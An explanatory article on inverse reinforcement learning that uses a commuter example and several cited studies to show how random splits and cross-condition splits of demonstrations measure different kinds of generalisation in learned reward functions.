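# Testing learned reward functions on held-out demonstrations: random splits and splits by condition

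## Learned rewards and why they are tested on unseen demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it did. The agent may be a driver, a mouse in a maze or a computer program. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, higher for those the agent seems to prefer. Researchers use reward functions to predict behaviour and to train machines to pursue the same goals. Both uses require the function to work on behaviour that wasn't available when it was fitted, so researchers usually hold back some of the recordings and test the function on those. The choice of recordings matters because a reward function can do well on a random sample but badly on a category that was missing from its training data.

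### Copying actions and inferring rewards

IRL is a branch of imitation learning, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines as a class of methods that transfer skills from an expert to a learner. The learner starts with a set of demonstrations. Each demonstration is a recorded trajectory of the states the expert passed through and the actions the expert took in them. For a drive from home to work, the states could be the car's positions, and the actions could be turning and braking. The learner ultimately needs a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state.

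The direct way to get a policy from recorded demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which treats the recordings as labelled examples and fits a function to them, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the right answer. Suppose a commuter turns left at the church every morning to reach the bypass, because the bypass has few traffic lights. A cloned policy will contain something like "at the church, turn left". This rule works on this commute but doesn't help in a town without the church. The policy can also fail on the original route, because a small error can put the car on a street that no recording covers, where further errors are more likely.

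IRL uses the same recordings to find what the chosen routes have in common, which here might be few lights, even if the drive takes some extra minutes. Once each light and each minute has a number attached, a route planner can work out a sensible drive through streets the commuter never used.

This is why people expect a reward to transfer to new settings better than a policy. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the view that a reward function is inherently more transferable, because a slight change in the environment can make a policy useless while the preferences behind it still apply. The new setting must share the features the reward is built on, as *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes, so a reward based on traffic lights and travel time can be used in any town where someone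 has counted the lights and timed the roads. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) relied on this in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, where they fitted a model to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers. They learned preferences for kinds of road (interstate or alley, many lanes or one) instead of particular roads, and argued that the model therefore generalises to places a driver has never visited.

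The argument is good, but it assumes that the fitted numbers represent the commuter's real preferences. Whether they do depends on how they were fitted.

### The maximum-entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced a widely used method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They started from the earlier idea that a good model of a driver should, on average, accumulate the same features as the driver. For example, their taxi paper describes a driver whose trips over a month include 136.3 miles of interstate and 12 bridges. The model's trips between the same endpoints should match those totals. But a model could do this by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, when it drives in circles for 136 miles. The principle of maximum entropy rules this out. Of all the probability distributions over routes that match the driver's feature totals, it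 selects the most evenly spread one, which favours no route more than the matching requires.

Where each action has one known outcome, that distribution has a simple form:

P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z

Here τ is a trajectory, in this case a complete route, and f(τ) lists its feature totals, such as minutes and traffic lights. The learned reward is w, a list of weights with one for each feature. The reward of the whole route is w · f(τ), found by multiplying each feature total by its weight and adding the results. The function exp turns that reward into a positive number, and Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over all the routes the driver could have taken, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Routes with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a route's probability by about 2.7. When the outcome of an action depends on chance, the formula also includes a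 factor for the probability of the outcomes.

The commuter has two routes. The bypass takes 20 minutes and has 2 lights, and the road through town takes 16 minutes and has 8. With an initial guess of −0.2 per minute and −0.3 per light, the bypass has a reward of −4.6 and the town road −5.6, so the formula gives the bypass a probability of 73%.

Fitting means adjusting w until the recorded routes are as probable as possible. Each adjustment follows the gradient of the log-probability of the demonstrations, which for this model is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. Suppose the commuter took the bypass on nine mornings out of ten. The observed average is 2.6 lights a trip, while the expected average is 3.6 when the model gives the bypass a probability of 73%. The difference is −1.0, so the weight on lights should go down, which makes routes with more lights less probable. For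 minutes, the observed average is 19.6 and the expected one is 18.9, so that weight should go up a little. The adjustments stop when the observed and expected counts agree, which in this example is when the model gives the bypass exactly 90%.

A real road network has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected counts with a recursion that works back from the destination and then forward from the start. Their map of the Pittsburgh area had over 300,000 road segments, and they described each route by 22 features.

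### Several rewards, one behaviour

The fitted model reproduces the commuter's habits perfectly, but its weights may still be wrong, because many other weights would fit equally well. Data from these two routes determine only the difference between their rewards, and the bypass always takes four more minutes and has six fewer lights. Any pair of weights that gives the correct difference will fit. The table shows three such pairs and what each predicts for another commute, where both routes have 5 lights but one takes 20 minutes and the other 26.

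| Weight per minute | Weight per light | Probability of the bypass, old commute | Probability of the quicker route, new commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.5 | 90% | 77% |
| 0 | −0.37 | 90% | 50% |
| +0.55 | 0 | 90% | 4% |

The last row describes someone who does not mind lights and enjoys long drives. This is implausible for most commuters, but more observations of the old commute would not count against it. When features always vary together across the available routes, the data cannot determine their separate weights. A fitting procedure that penalises large weights will still return a single answer (a penalty on the sum of their absolute values would return the middle row), but only because the penalty favours that answer over others that fit the commuter's behaviour equally well.

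The maximum-entropy principle makes the distribution over routes unique, but not the reward function. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) therefore seems too generous in describing the principle as a means of obtaining a unique reward function. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) is more careful. It says that maximum entropy deals with the fact that many policies can explain a set of demonstrations, but not with the fact that many rewards can explain a policy.

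Some of this ambiguity is there however rich the features are. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, as Ziebart and colleagues point out. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the best route the best, so someone who observes only optimal choices can never learn the scale. (In the maximum-entropy model the scale does have an effect. Doubling the weights in the table's first row raises the probability of the bypass from 90% to about 99%, so the overall size of the weights expresses how consistently the commuter picks the better route.)

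A less obvious case is potential-based shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number that makes later rewards count for less. The optimal policy stays the same whatever Φ is. To see why on the commute, set γ to 1 and let Φ measure closeness to work. Each junction's value comes in on arrival and goes out again on departure, so over a whole trip only Φ(work) − Φ(home) remains. That amount is the same for both routes and cannot alter the choice between them.

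The extra terms are harmless in the original town, where the shaped and unshaped rewards are indistinguishable, but they can cause problems when the roads change. Fu and colleagues show that a shaped reward which scores states and actions has the old environment built into it. If turning right at the bank used to bring the car closer to work, the turn carries a bonus. If the street beyond it is then closed, the turn no longer brings the car closer but still earns the bonus, so a planner that maximises this reward may choose badly.

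Demonstrations from several different circumstances can rule out some of the reward functions that would otherwise fit, and there are theorems on when only one remains. In practice, researchers seldom know whether only one remains, so they test the learned reward on unseen demonstrations.

### Withholding demonstrations

When the true reward is known, Arora and Doshi recommend in their survey comparing how much of it the expert's policy and the learned policy each collect. Comparing the true and learned reward functions number by number would penalise differences that don't affect behaviour. But nobody knows the true reward for human drivers. To judge whether a result generalises, Arora and Doshi also suggest withholding a few demonstration trajectories from the learner and comparing them with what the learned policy does.

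Ziebart and colleagues had already done this with the taxi data. They trained on 20% of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403. Given the start and the destination, their model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. That is decent evidence that the weights describe more than the training trips. The figures pool all the test trips, though, so they don't show how well the weights would predict routes for a driver, or in a district of Pittsburgh, with no trips in the training set.

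Arora and Doshi do not discuss which trajectories to withhold, and the commuter example suggests that this is the important choice. Even one morning on the new commute begins to separate the three rows of the table, which more mornings on the old commute cannot do.

Here, a condition is a labelled circumstance shared by a group of demonstrations: the type of behaviour, the person demonstrating, the task, the body or the environment. What people do often differs between conditions. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students to choose among routes between two familiar points in six situations, including the morning rush hour, midnight and just after snow. Only six students chose the same route every time, while eleven used two routes and four used three.

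A set of 100 recorded drives might contain 50 from each of two conditions, calm and hurried. A mixed split divides whole drives at random so that both conditions appear in training and in testing. A cross-condition split keeps every drive from at least one condition out of training and tests on those drives.

| Split | Training drives | Test drives |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 40 calm, 40 hurried | 10 calm, 10 hurried |
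| Cross-condition, hurried withheld | 50 calm | 50 hurried |
| Cross-condition, calm withheld | 50 hurried | 50 calm |

In both kinds of split, the test drives are left out of training. In the mixed split, however, the training set includes 40 other hurried drives, and weights that misdescribe hurried driving will fit those 40 badly. When all the hurried drives are held out, nothing in training corrects such weights, and the score depends on whether preferences inferred from calm driving also account for hurried driving. They might not, because fitting produced the wrong weights out of the many that suited the calm drives, or because a hurried driver wants something different.

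Papers use different names for these two tests. Some report results on "seen" and "unseen" tasks or people, and others report "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" results. "Leave-one-group-out" usually means a cross-condition split repeated until each condition has been the test set. These labels are not exact equivalents, since "out-of-distribution" can refer to altered physics or noisier sensors with no group of demonstrations withheld, and "unseen" sometimes means only that the individual recordings were new. A paper's account of which demonstrations went into training is a safer guide to which test was run.

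## What each split measures

A test score estimates how well a learned reward would do on a new demonstration, and the split determines what kind of new demonstration that is. A reward may do well on one kind and badly on another, so its score can depend on the split.

### Two target quantities

Write each demonstration as a pair (τ, c), where τ is the trajectory and c is the label of its condition, such as "calm" or "hurried" for the 100 drives described earlier. Let D be the training demonstrations, r_D the reward fitted to them, and S(r_D, τ) a score for how well that reward accounts for τ, such as the log-probability of τ under the maximum-entropy model. There are two expected scores to estimate:

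- Known-condition score: the average of S(r_D, τ) when c is one of the conditions in D, and each condition turns up as often as it does in D.
- New-condition score: the average of S(r_D, τ) when c is a condition that does not occur in D.

In both cases, τ is a new trajectory, and the average is over new trajectories and the training sets that researchers might have collected.

A theorem in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2019) determines which score each split estimates. Cross-validation repeats a split so that each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. Its average error is an unbiased estimate of future error if the withheld data are related to the rest as future cases will be to the training data, meaning that the pair (test data, training data) has the same joint distribution in the split as in the intended use. This is because the error is a function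 of that pair, so two pairs with the same distribution have the same average error. Rabinowicz and Rosset worked with squared error, and *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (Yuval and Rosset, 2025) showed that the condition is sufficient for any measure of error.

The mixed split withholds some hurried drives and leaves 40 others in the training set. A future hurried drive would be in much the same position as the withheld ones, so the mixed split estimates the known-condition score. Withholding all the hurried drives makes them stand in for drives in a condition that nobody has recorded, so the result is evidence about the new-condition score.

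A model's error can be much higher on new conditions than on known ones. Suppose the detour that a driver accepts to avoid traffic lights has a variance of 4 squared minutes between conditions and 1 between drives in the same condition. A model trained on many drives from a condition can estimate the average detour there, so its mean squared error is about 1. For a new condition, it can only predict the average over all conditions, so its error is about 5. A random split of the drives gives an error of about 1, which is correct for the known conditions but far too low for a new one.

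Rabinowicz and Rosset stress that correlation between observations does no harm in a random split if future observations will share that correlation. Researchers often avoid random splits whenever their observations are correlated.

The new-condition score is a good guide to performance in future conditions only if the withheld condition resembles them. *Approximating leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2025) describes the method as estimating performance for new exchangeable groups, which are groups that could swap labels without changing what anyone expects of them. The 25 taxi drivers in Ziebart and colleagues' data might qualify, in which case withholding each in turn would give a reasonable estimate for a 26th driver from the same company. Calm and hurried driving are not a sample from a larger set of conditions, so the score on hurried drives mainly measures performance on hurried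 drives. Withholding one of two conditions also removes half the variety in the training data, whereas withholding one of 25 drivers removes very little.

### From time steps to environments

In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) advise researchers to decide what will be new when the model is in use before choosing a split. For demonstrations, the possible splits can be ordered roughly by how much is new in the held-out data, from least to most.

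| Withheld unit | What training still contains | Claim the score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | The steps just before and after it | The model can fill gaps in a recording |
| Trajectory | Other trajectories from the same session, person and condition | The reward predicts more demonstrations of the same kind |
| Recording session | Other sessions with the same person | The reward predicts the same people on another day |
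| Demonstrator | Other people doing the same task | The reward predicts someone new |
| Behaviour type or task | The same people doing other things | Preferences inferred from one activity account for another |
| Environment | The same task under other layouts or dynamics | The reward leads to good behaviour in a new setting |

Splitting by time step is a faulty test of nearly every claim about a reward. A car's position and steering barely change in a tenth of a second, so a model trained on the steps on either side of a withheld one can do well on it after learning almost nothing about the driver. Repeating the split many times doesn't help. As Baygin and colleagues point out, the repetitions may agree closely and still measure the wrong thing. If the claim is about new people, they count 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people as 30 independent units.

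How much this matters in practice varies. In *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, Shulman (2026) trained neural networks to predict the motion of a 27-gram quadrotor from short windows of flight recordings. He compared two training sets of 16,000 windows each. One took a quarter of its windows from the 26 flights used for evaluation, and the other took none. Including those windows lowered the error in predicted position one second ahead from 0.299 to 0.262 metres, or by 12%. The 95% interval for the difference just includes zero, so the result is negative under the rule Shulman had registered beforehand. The differences at half a second and two seconds were clearer, but he had designated them secondary. The effect looks real but modest, even though the test was severe, with about 90% of the added windows falling inside a stretch of flight also used for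 evaluation.

Withholding whole trajectories removes the problem of neighbouring steps. The mixed split does this and is sound for the claim in the table's second row, but it leaves other drives from the same morning in the training set, which share the day's rain and roadworks. If the reward has to work for the same driver on other days, the split should withhold whole days. Yuval and Rosset analyse this case with a model in which every observation has one offset for the person and another for the day. The best prediction for a known person on a new day uses the person's estimated offset and sets the day's to zero.

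The last row comes closest to testing the original goal of IRL, which was to learn a reward that still applies when the environment changes. In simulations, researchers can test this without demonstrations from the new environment, because they know the true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) generates 100 random variants of each test problem, changing how actions lead to new states and how strongly the future is discounted. For each variant, it computes the best policy under the learned reward and reports what fraction of the attainable true reward that policy loses. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also scores learned rewards on environments with altered dynamics. Some errors appear only in such tests. For example, no split of the drives from the old town can reveal the problem with the shaped reward, which gives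 a bonus for turning right at the bank.

### Recognising the group

Data from the same person or recording usually share recognisable features, and a flexible model can use these instead of what it was meant to learn. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give an example with four people and a program that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease here, and a program tested on people it has never seen gets about half of them right. But if each person contributes ten measurements and the split is random, the program scores 100% by learning to identify the four people. It learns that 0.4 means healthy, for example, because the other measurements at that speed came from a healthy person.

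This is a form of leakage, meaning that information reaches training which would not be available in the use the test is meant to represent. Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, works out how large the effect should be. His subject is software that identifies a drone's type from its radio signals. The data are a few long recordings cut into many short segments, and a random split puts segments of the same recording on both sides. The derivation makes three assumptions:

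- Each recording contains only one type of drone.
- The features of a segment reveal which recording it came from, for example through background interference.
- The model is flexible enough to learn which recording goes with which type.

Under these assumptions, a model can identify the recording and look up its type, so the random split reports an error rate near zero. Let R* be the lowest error rate that any model could achieve on segments of new recordings. Then

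optimism = error on new recordings − error the split reports ≈ R* − 0 = R*

The overstatement is therefore largest when the real task is hard. If the drone's signal alone were enough for perfect identification, R* would be zero and the leak would make no difference.

R* is a lower limit, because a model that has learned to recognise recordings may do worse on new ones than the best model could. Shulman's simulation illustrates this. He gave each segment 20 features. One could identify the drone type with at most 65% accuracy, and the other 19 carried an offset specific to the recording. With eight recordings per type and large offsets, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) scored 100% on a random split and about 50%, which is chance, on whole withheld recordings. This gap of 50 points is well above the 35 that the formula gives, though Shulman treats the result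 as matching the formula. With the offsets set to zero, the scores on the two splits agreed to within about a point.

The number of recordings matters too. By Thomas Cover's theorem on separating points, a linear classifier that uses the 19 offset features can fit any assignment of types to as many as 19 recordings. For 38 recordings, it can fit a given assignment with a probability of one half. More flexible models can fit assignments to more recordings, and the random forest still scored 97% on a random split of 64. In real data with four recordings of each of two drone types, the score on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.74 to 0.46, again about chance, when Shulman withheld whole recordings.

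### Measured inflation in supervised learning

Two other experiments changed only the split. In *Refnd*, Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) predicted how strongly 11,059 peptides (short proteins) inhibit the bacterium *E. coli*. Many of the peptides are slight variants of one another. One split was random, and another was designed to keep peptides that share more than half their sequence on the same side. The researchers used training sets of equal size and repeated everything with ten random seeds. The figures are correlations between predicted and measured potency.

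| Model | Random split | Similarity-controlled split |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.599 | 0.516 |
| Small neural network | 0.664 | 0.505 |

The change in ranking matters more than the lower scores. Someone who relied on the random split would choose the neural network, although it has no advantage on unfamiliar peptide families.

Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, found a smaller effect in 10,661 images of blood cells from 73 people, some with leukaemia. Both classifiers used features from a fixed, pretrained network. Their AUROC (the probability of ranking a random cancerous cell above a random normal one) was 0.039 higher when cells from the same person could appear in both training and testing (for one classifier, 0.920 against 0.880). Albzour expects a larger difference for networks that can adapt their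 features to individual patients, but did not test this.

Lavertu and colleagues regard the lower figure as closer to real-world performance, and for new families of peptides it probably is. But some of this inflation reflects real accuracy on peptides similar to those in training. On the test peptides with a very similar neighbour in training, the neural network's correlation was 0.729, so even the random split's average may be too low for a chemist who makes small changes to known peptides.

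### What carries over to learned rewards

The theorem about matching the split to the use applies fully to learned reward functions, since it doesn't depend on what the model predicts or how it is scored. Shulman's formula doesn't carry over, because it requires every recording to have a single right answer that the model can look up, and a demonstration is a long series of choices. Recognising a hurried driver gives a model some information about the next turn, but not enough to determine it.

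A closer parallel is another experiment by Saeb and colleagues, on phone sensor data from 30 people who each sat, stood, lay down, walked, and climbed and descended stairs. Everyone did all six activities, so recognising the person can't reveal the activity. The error rate was still about 2% with random splits, compared with 7% to 27% when the people tested were absent from training, depending on how many other people the model was trained on. Data on how a particular person walks evidently helps a great deal in recognising that person's walking, and data on a driver's habits should help in a similar way.

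How much a reward can exploit such knowledge depends on its form. The commuter's reward uses the same two weights for every drive, so it cannot encode the habits of one morning. A neural network that assigns a reward to each location can. *BC-IRL* (2023) shows that maximum-entropy rewards of this sort, in a simple navigation task, are high near the demonstrated states and give little guidance elsewhere. Withheld trajectories would score well on such a reward only if they passed through the same places.

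Rewards can also fail without leakage or memorising. A mixed split of drives on the old commute would give the same score to all three pairs of weights that fit those drives, although the pairs disagree about the new commute. For these reasons, the supervised results are a warning, but forecasting how much a learned reward will lose requires experiments on rewards.

### When the harder test is the wrong one

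Some learned rewards only need to work in the conditions they were learned from. A navigation service might fit a reward to each subscriber's calm and hurried drives, then use it to predict that subscriber's next drive. The mixed split matches this use, provided that future drives will contain about the same proportions of each. Withholding all the hurried drives would understate how well the service works, because in use it will always have some hurried drives to fit. Saeb and colleagues argue strongly for withholding whole people when a diagnostic program will be used on new patients, but they accept training and testing on the same person when the aim is to predict that person's future. In that case, they would split the records by time.

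Max Little, who reviewed their paper, makes a broader case against withholding groups in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). When people differ a lot, withholding one gives the training and test data different distributions. If that person's data contained an essential part of the pattern, no method could do well without them. With few people, the results also vary widely depending on who is withheld. Withholding groups doesn't remove confounds that all the groups share, either. If the healthy participants are all younger than the patients, a program that detects only age will seem to detect the disease. Similarly, every driver in the taxi data drives for a living, so withholding drivers one at a time could not show whether the weights suit commuters.

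Little's objection about mismatched distributions is weak when the next case will be a new person, because the mismatch is then part of what the test should measure. His co-author Gaël Varoquaux makes the same point about diagnosis. The objection is much stronger when the split is harsher than any real use. A company that has recordings of both calm and hurried driving has no reason to release a reward fitted to calm driving alone. It might still run that test to answer the reasonable scientific question of whether one set of preferences explains both kinds of driving, but the score would not predict how the product will perform.

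To set the difficulty of a split, Lavertu and colleagues recommend collecting a sample of the cases the model will be used on and measuring how far each is from its nearest neighbour in the training data. The split should then put test cases at about the same distances. For a reward used to plan routes in a new city, this might mean withholding whole districts and training on both calm and hurried drives from all the others.

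## Building the two splits

Comparing the mixed split with the cross-condition split is useful when they differ only in that the mixed split trains on some demonstrations from the test condition. Other differences can easily arise, such as more training data in one split or a second change that accompanies the new condition. Making a few decisions in the right order, before anyone fits a reward, prevents most of them. For example, researchers might have 100 drives, 20 in each of five styles they asked drivers to adopt: calm, hurried, cautious, fuel-saving and sightseeing.

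### Claims and labels

The claim has to come before the split, because it determines what to withhold. Here the claim is that the reward predicts routes in a driving style missing from its training data, so the split withholds a whole style.

Next, researchers should give every demonstration a condition label. They should do this before fitting any reward function, since anyone who has seen which drives a reward function predicts badly may define the conditions around those drives. The label should also be based on something known before the drive began, such as the instruction, the driver or the date.

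A label based on the outcome can decide the result of the test. In the earlier example, the commuter took the bypass on nine mornings out of ten. Suppose a researcher labels the tenth morning "hurried" because the commuter took the quicker road through town. Withholding the hurried condition leaves nine bypass mornings for training. Without a penalty on large weights, the maximum-entropy fit then pushes the probability of the bypass towards 100%, so the withheld morning gets a probability near zero. The reward would fail this test whatever the commuter wanted. A diary showing early meetings on three of the ten mornings would give a better label, because the commuter could take either route on those days.

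Splitting by condition is easier in simulation. In *Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations*, Sreeramdass, Paleja and colleagues (2025) wrote programs to act as the experts, so they chose factors such as a robot's running speed as inputs.

### Keeping each source on one side

One drive becomes 60 files if three cameras film it, each video is cut into ten clips, and each clip is mirrored once. If researchers split the files at random, nearly every test file will have closely related files in training. To prevent this, they can label each file with the identifier of its source recording (here, the drive) and assign whole recordings to either training or test. Baygin and colleagues recommend grouping every source with its derivatives before splitting, and also searching for near-duplicates that the identifiers miss.

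Demonstrations can also share a source less obviously. In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for robot arms on 32,000 pairs, each an executed action sequence and a generated video of the same actions. (Their model learns from measured execution quality, so this isn't IRL.) The pairs came from only 8,000 starting states, with four candidate action sequences for each. A random split of pairs would test the model on scenes it had trained on. Kong and colleagues instead grouped their splits by source trajectory.

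Anything else that learns from data, including feature scaling, feature selection and image encoders, should also be fitted without the held-out demonstrations. Kong and colleagues fitted their normalisation on the training set only. Baygin and colleagues show the danger with a constructed example that has random labels and pure noise as features. Choosing features on all the data before cross-validation gives an accuracy of 93.3%, while choosing them within each training set gives 51.7%, about chance.

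In IRL, information can also leak through the simulator that many methods run while fitting the reward. If the claim is about new environments, the simulator must not contain the withheld ones. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, enforce this in Labyrinth, a benchmark of small mazes, by letting methods practise only in the training mazes. The software stores each maze as a graph and computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint, to ensure that no layout appears twice across the training, validation and test sets.

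A hash finds only exact copies. Gavenski and Rodrigues note that two small mazes with different walls can share the same path from start to goal, which makes their demonstrations the same. It is safer to compare the trajectories as well as the environments.

### Matching the sizes

Withholding the hurried drives leaves 80 drives for training and 20 for testing. A mixed split can match both numbers by dividing each style's 20 drives into five groups of four and holding out a different group from each style in each of five rounds. Each round uses 16 drives from every style for training, 80 in all, and the other 20 for testing. After five rounds, each hurried drive has been tested once, so both splits provide scores for the same 20 hurried drives, from rewards fitted to 80 drives each.

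| Design | Training drives for each fit | Hurried drives scored |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold hurried | 20 from each of the other four styles: 80 | All 20 |
| Mixed, five rounds | 16 from each of the five styles: 80 | The same 20, four per round |
| Train on calm only | 20 calm: 20 | All 20 |
| Small mixed split, five rounds | 4 from each of the five styles: 20 | The same 20, four per round |

The fair comparison for the third row is with the fourth, not the second. The part of a reward's squared error due to limited data is roughly inversely proportional to the sample size, so it is about four times as large with 20 drives as with 80. The calm-only reward would therefore look worse than the mixed one in the second row even if all five styles expressed identical preferences.

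The two training sets always differ in something besides the hurried drives. If the total stays at 80, adding 16 hurried drives means removing four from each of the other styles. An extra fit on 64 drives, 16 from each of the other four styles, separates the two effects. Comparing it with the mixed split shows the effect of adding the hurried drives, and comparing it with the first row shows the effect of adding 16 more drives in the other styles.

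If some conditions have more demonstrations than others, researchers can draw random subsets from the larger conditions and repeat the draw several times. If demonstrations vary in length, it makes sense to match minutes of recording too.

### Which conditions to withhold

Leaving out one style at a time requires fitting the reward function five times. This approach suits claims about how a reward function trained on varied styles performs on a new one. The five scores are best reported separately, because an average could hide a style on which the reward function fails completely.

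Training on one style and testing on each of the others also takes five fits, but gives 20 scores. These scores show how well a reward learned from one style predicts drives in another, and it may transfer better in one direction than the other. If sightseers use many kinds of road and calm drivers always use the bypass, sightseeing data may determine weights that calm data do not. To score each style on itself as well, researchers can fit every reward to 16 drives and keep four for testing.

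A third design withholds a combination of factors that each appear in training. If some of the drives took place in rain, training could include calm drives in both kinds of weather and hurried drives on dry roads, leaving hurried drives in rain for the test. Since the reward has been fitted to hurry and to rain separately, the test checks whether their effects combine as the model assumes. This test is usually easier than one that withholds all hurried driving.

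Labyrinth lets researchers vary such factors separately, and Gavenski and Rodrigues show why that helps. In the default mazes, the agent starts at the lower left and the goal is at the upper right, so most correct moves are "up" or "right" regardless of the wall layout. If the data are split by wall layout, a policy can still use this pattern in mazes it has never seen. Moving the start and the goal makes the four moves about equally common.

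For a factor with a scale, such as speed, the split can test either interpolation or extrapolation. Sreeramdass and colleagues divided the range of each factor into five equal intervals. For interpolation, they trained on the first, third and fifth and tested on the second and fourth. For extrapolation, they trained on the second and fourth and tested on the first and fifth. They ran their imitation method, which tries to produce new variations of the demonstrated behaviour, on three simulated tasks. With 50 attempts at each target, its error was 18.3% lower than the next-best method's in interpolation and 24.6% lower in extrapolation.

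Those comparisons of methods within a split are fair. Comparing errors between the two splits would be unfair because the training sets differed in size. With five demonstrations per interval, the interpolation runs trained on 15 demonstrations and the extrapolation runs on 10. The test intervals also differed. A matched design could test on the fourth interval both times, training on the third and fifth for interpolation and on the second and third for extrapolation, with ten demonstrations in each case.

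An intermediate value doesn't guarantee intermediate behaviour, either. All the methods did about equally well at interpolating the speed of a running robot, and Sreeramdass and colleagues suggest this is because its gait changes so much with speed. A fast walk and a slow run may differ considerably even when their speeds are close.

### Tuning without the test condition

To fit a reward, researchers have to choose settings such as how heavily to penalise large weights, how big a network to use and when to stop training. These choices can matter as much as the method. In Labyrinth, behaviour cloning solved 2% of the test mazes after 1,000 passes through the training data, 34% after 10,000, and 53% when the network was also made larger.

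Researchers who try twelve settings and keep the one that does best on the hurried drives have used those drives for training, in effect. The best of twelve scores also owes something to luck. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the setting on conditions inside the training set. With five styles and twelve settings, it works like this:

1. Set the hurried drives aside.
2. For each setting, fit a reward to three of the other four styles (60 drives) and score it on the fourth. Repeat until each of the four has had its turn. This takes 4 × 12 = 48 fits.
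3. Take the setting with the best average score and fit one reward with it to all 80 drives.
4. Score that reward on the hurried drives, once.

That makes 49 fits, or 245 when the procedure is repeated for every style. Baygin and colleagues give the general count as K_o(K_i|Λ| + 1), where K_o is the number of outer rounds, K_i the number of inner rounds and |Λ| the number of settings. At ten minutes a fit, 245 fits take about 41 hours, and a mixed split with the same nested structure takes another 41 hours. Choosing one setting in advance, using other data, cuts the total for both splits to ten fits.

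Researchers also need to decide when to stop training without using the hurried drives, because stopping when the score on those drives peaks would spoil the test. During the inner fits, they can record how many passes it takes for the score on the inner test style to peak. The final fit in step 3 has no spare style to watch, so it can run for the average of those numbers.

The inner rounds should withhold whole styles too. Random inner splits would favour settings that work well on familiar styles, such as a light penalty that lets the reward fit their quirks. The final score would still be valid, but it would measure a badly tuned reward, and part of the difference between the two splits would come from the tuning. For the mixed split, random inner splits are right. A reward trained on a single style has no other style to tune on, so it makes sense to fix its settings beforehand.

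Each outer round may select a different setting, so the five scores measure the whole procedure, including tuning. To produce a reward for use, researchers run the inner procedure once more with all five styles, which takes 60 fits to choose a setting and one more to fit the final reward.

A validation score can greatly overstate performance on the test set. In Labyrinth, a method called IUPE solved 21% of the validation mazes but 5% of the test mazes, although both sets contained 100 new mazes from the same generator. Gavenski and Rodrigues take this as evidence that the method hadn't learned to navigate. Using the validation mazes to decide when to stop training would also produce a drop like this.

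### Bodies and activities in ImpedanceMimic

In *ImpedanceMimic*, Jammot and Özdil (2026) split one large collection of human movement in three ways. They trained a policy that makes a simulated body follow a recorded motion while its feet press on the ground with realistic force. The policy sets the stiffness, damping and target position of each joint. They wrote the training reward by hand, so the experiment tests an imitation policy rather than a learned reward, but the design would work equally well for learned rewards.

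The data are 8,493 clips cut from 972 recordings of 129 people. Nine datasets contributed, covering six activities: walking, running, standing, sideways movement, flexion and jumping. The three tests were:

- Seen subjects: withhold a random 20% of each person's clips in each activity, and train on the other 6,796.
- Unseen subjects: withhold 22 people, with at least one from every dataset, and train on the 7,128 clips of the other 107.
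- Withheld activity: train on five activities and test on the sixth, repeated for each activity.

Some datasets complicated the last test because they record only one activity. The largest has 49 people, who only stand. When standing is withheld, none of those people appear in the training data, so testing on them would combine a new activity with a new body. Jammot and Özdil therefore removed such datasets from the affected tests, which excluded 49 people from the standing test, 23 from walking and 18 from running. This left 4,112 test clips. Removing the datasets did not reduce the training data, because they contained only the withheld activity. The removal also meant that every laboratory in the test had contributed to training.

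For each controller, the table gives survival (the share of a clip that the simulated body completes before it falls) and the correlation between simulated and measured vertical force. Both are averaged over the six activities.

| Controller | Seen subjects | Unseen subjects | Withheld activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpedanceMimic | 96.9%, 0.80 | 98.1%, 0.76 | 89.6%, 0.72 |
| Fixed stiffness and damping | 93.0%, 0.73 | 91.5%, 0.70 | 69.8%, 0.59 |
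| Direct torque | 95.4%, 0.82 | 79.2%, 0.79 | 79.3%, 0.71 |
| Simulated muscles | 84.8%, 0.77 | 75.3%, 0.74 | 63.9%, 0.68 |

ImpedanceMimic's average error in joint angle rose from 2.28° for seen subjects to 2.45° for unseen subjects and 3.21° for withheld activities.

In the two cross-condition tests, survival with the fixed-stiffness controller barely drops on new people but falls 23 points on new activities. With the torque controller, it falls 16 points on either. Fixed stiffness would therefore look like the more robust of the two if only people were withheld, and the less robust if only activities were.

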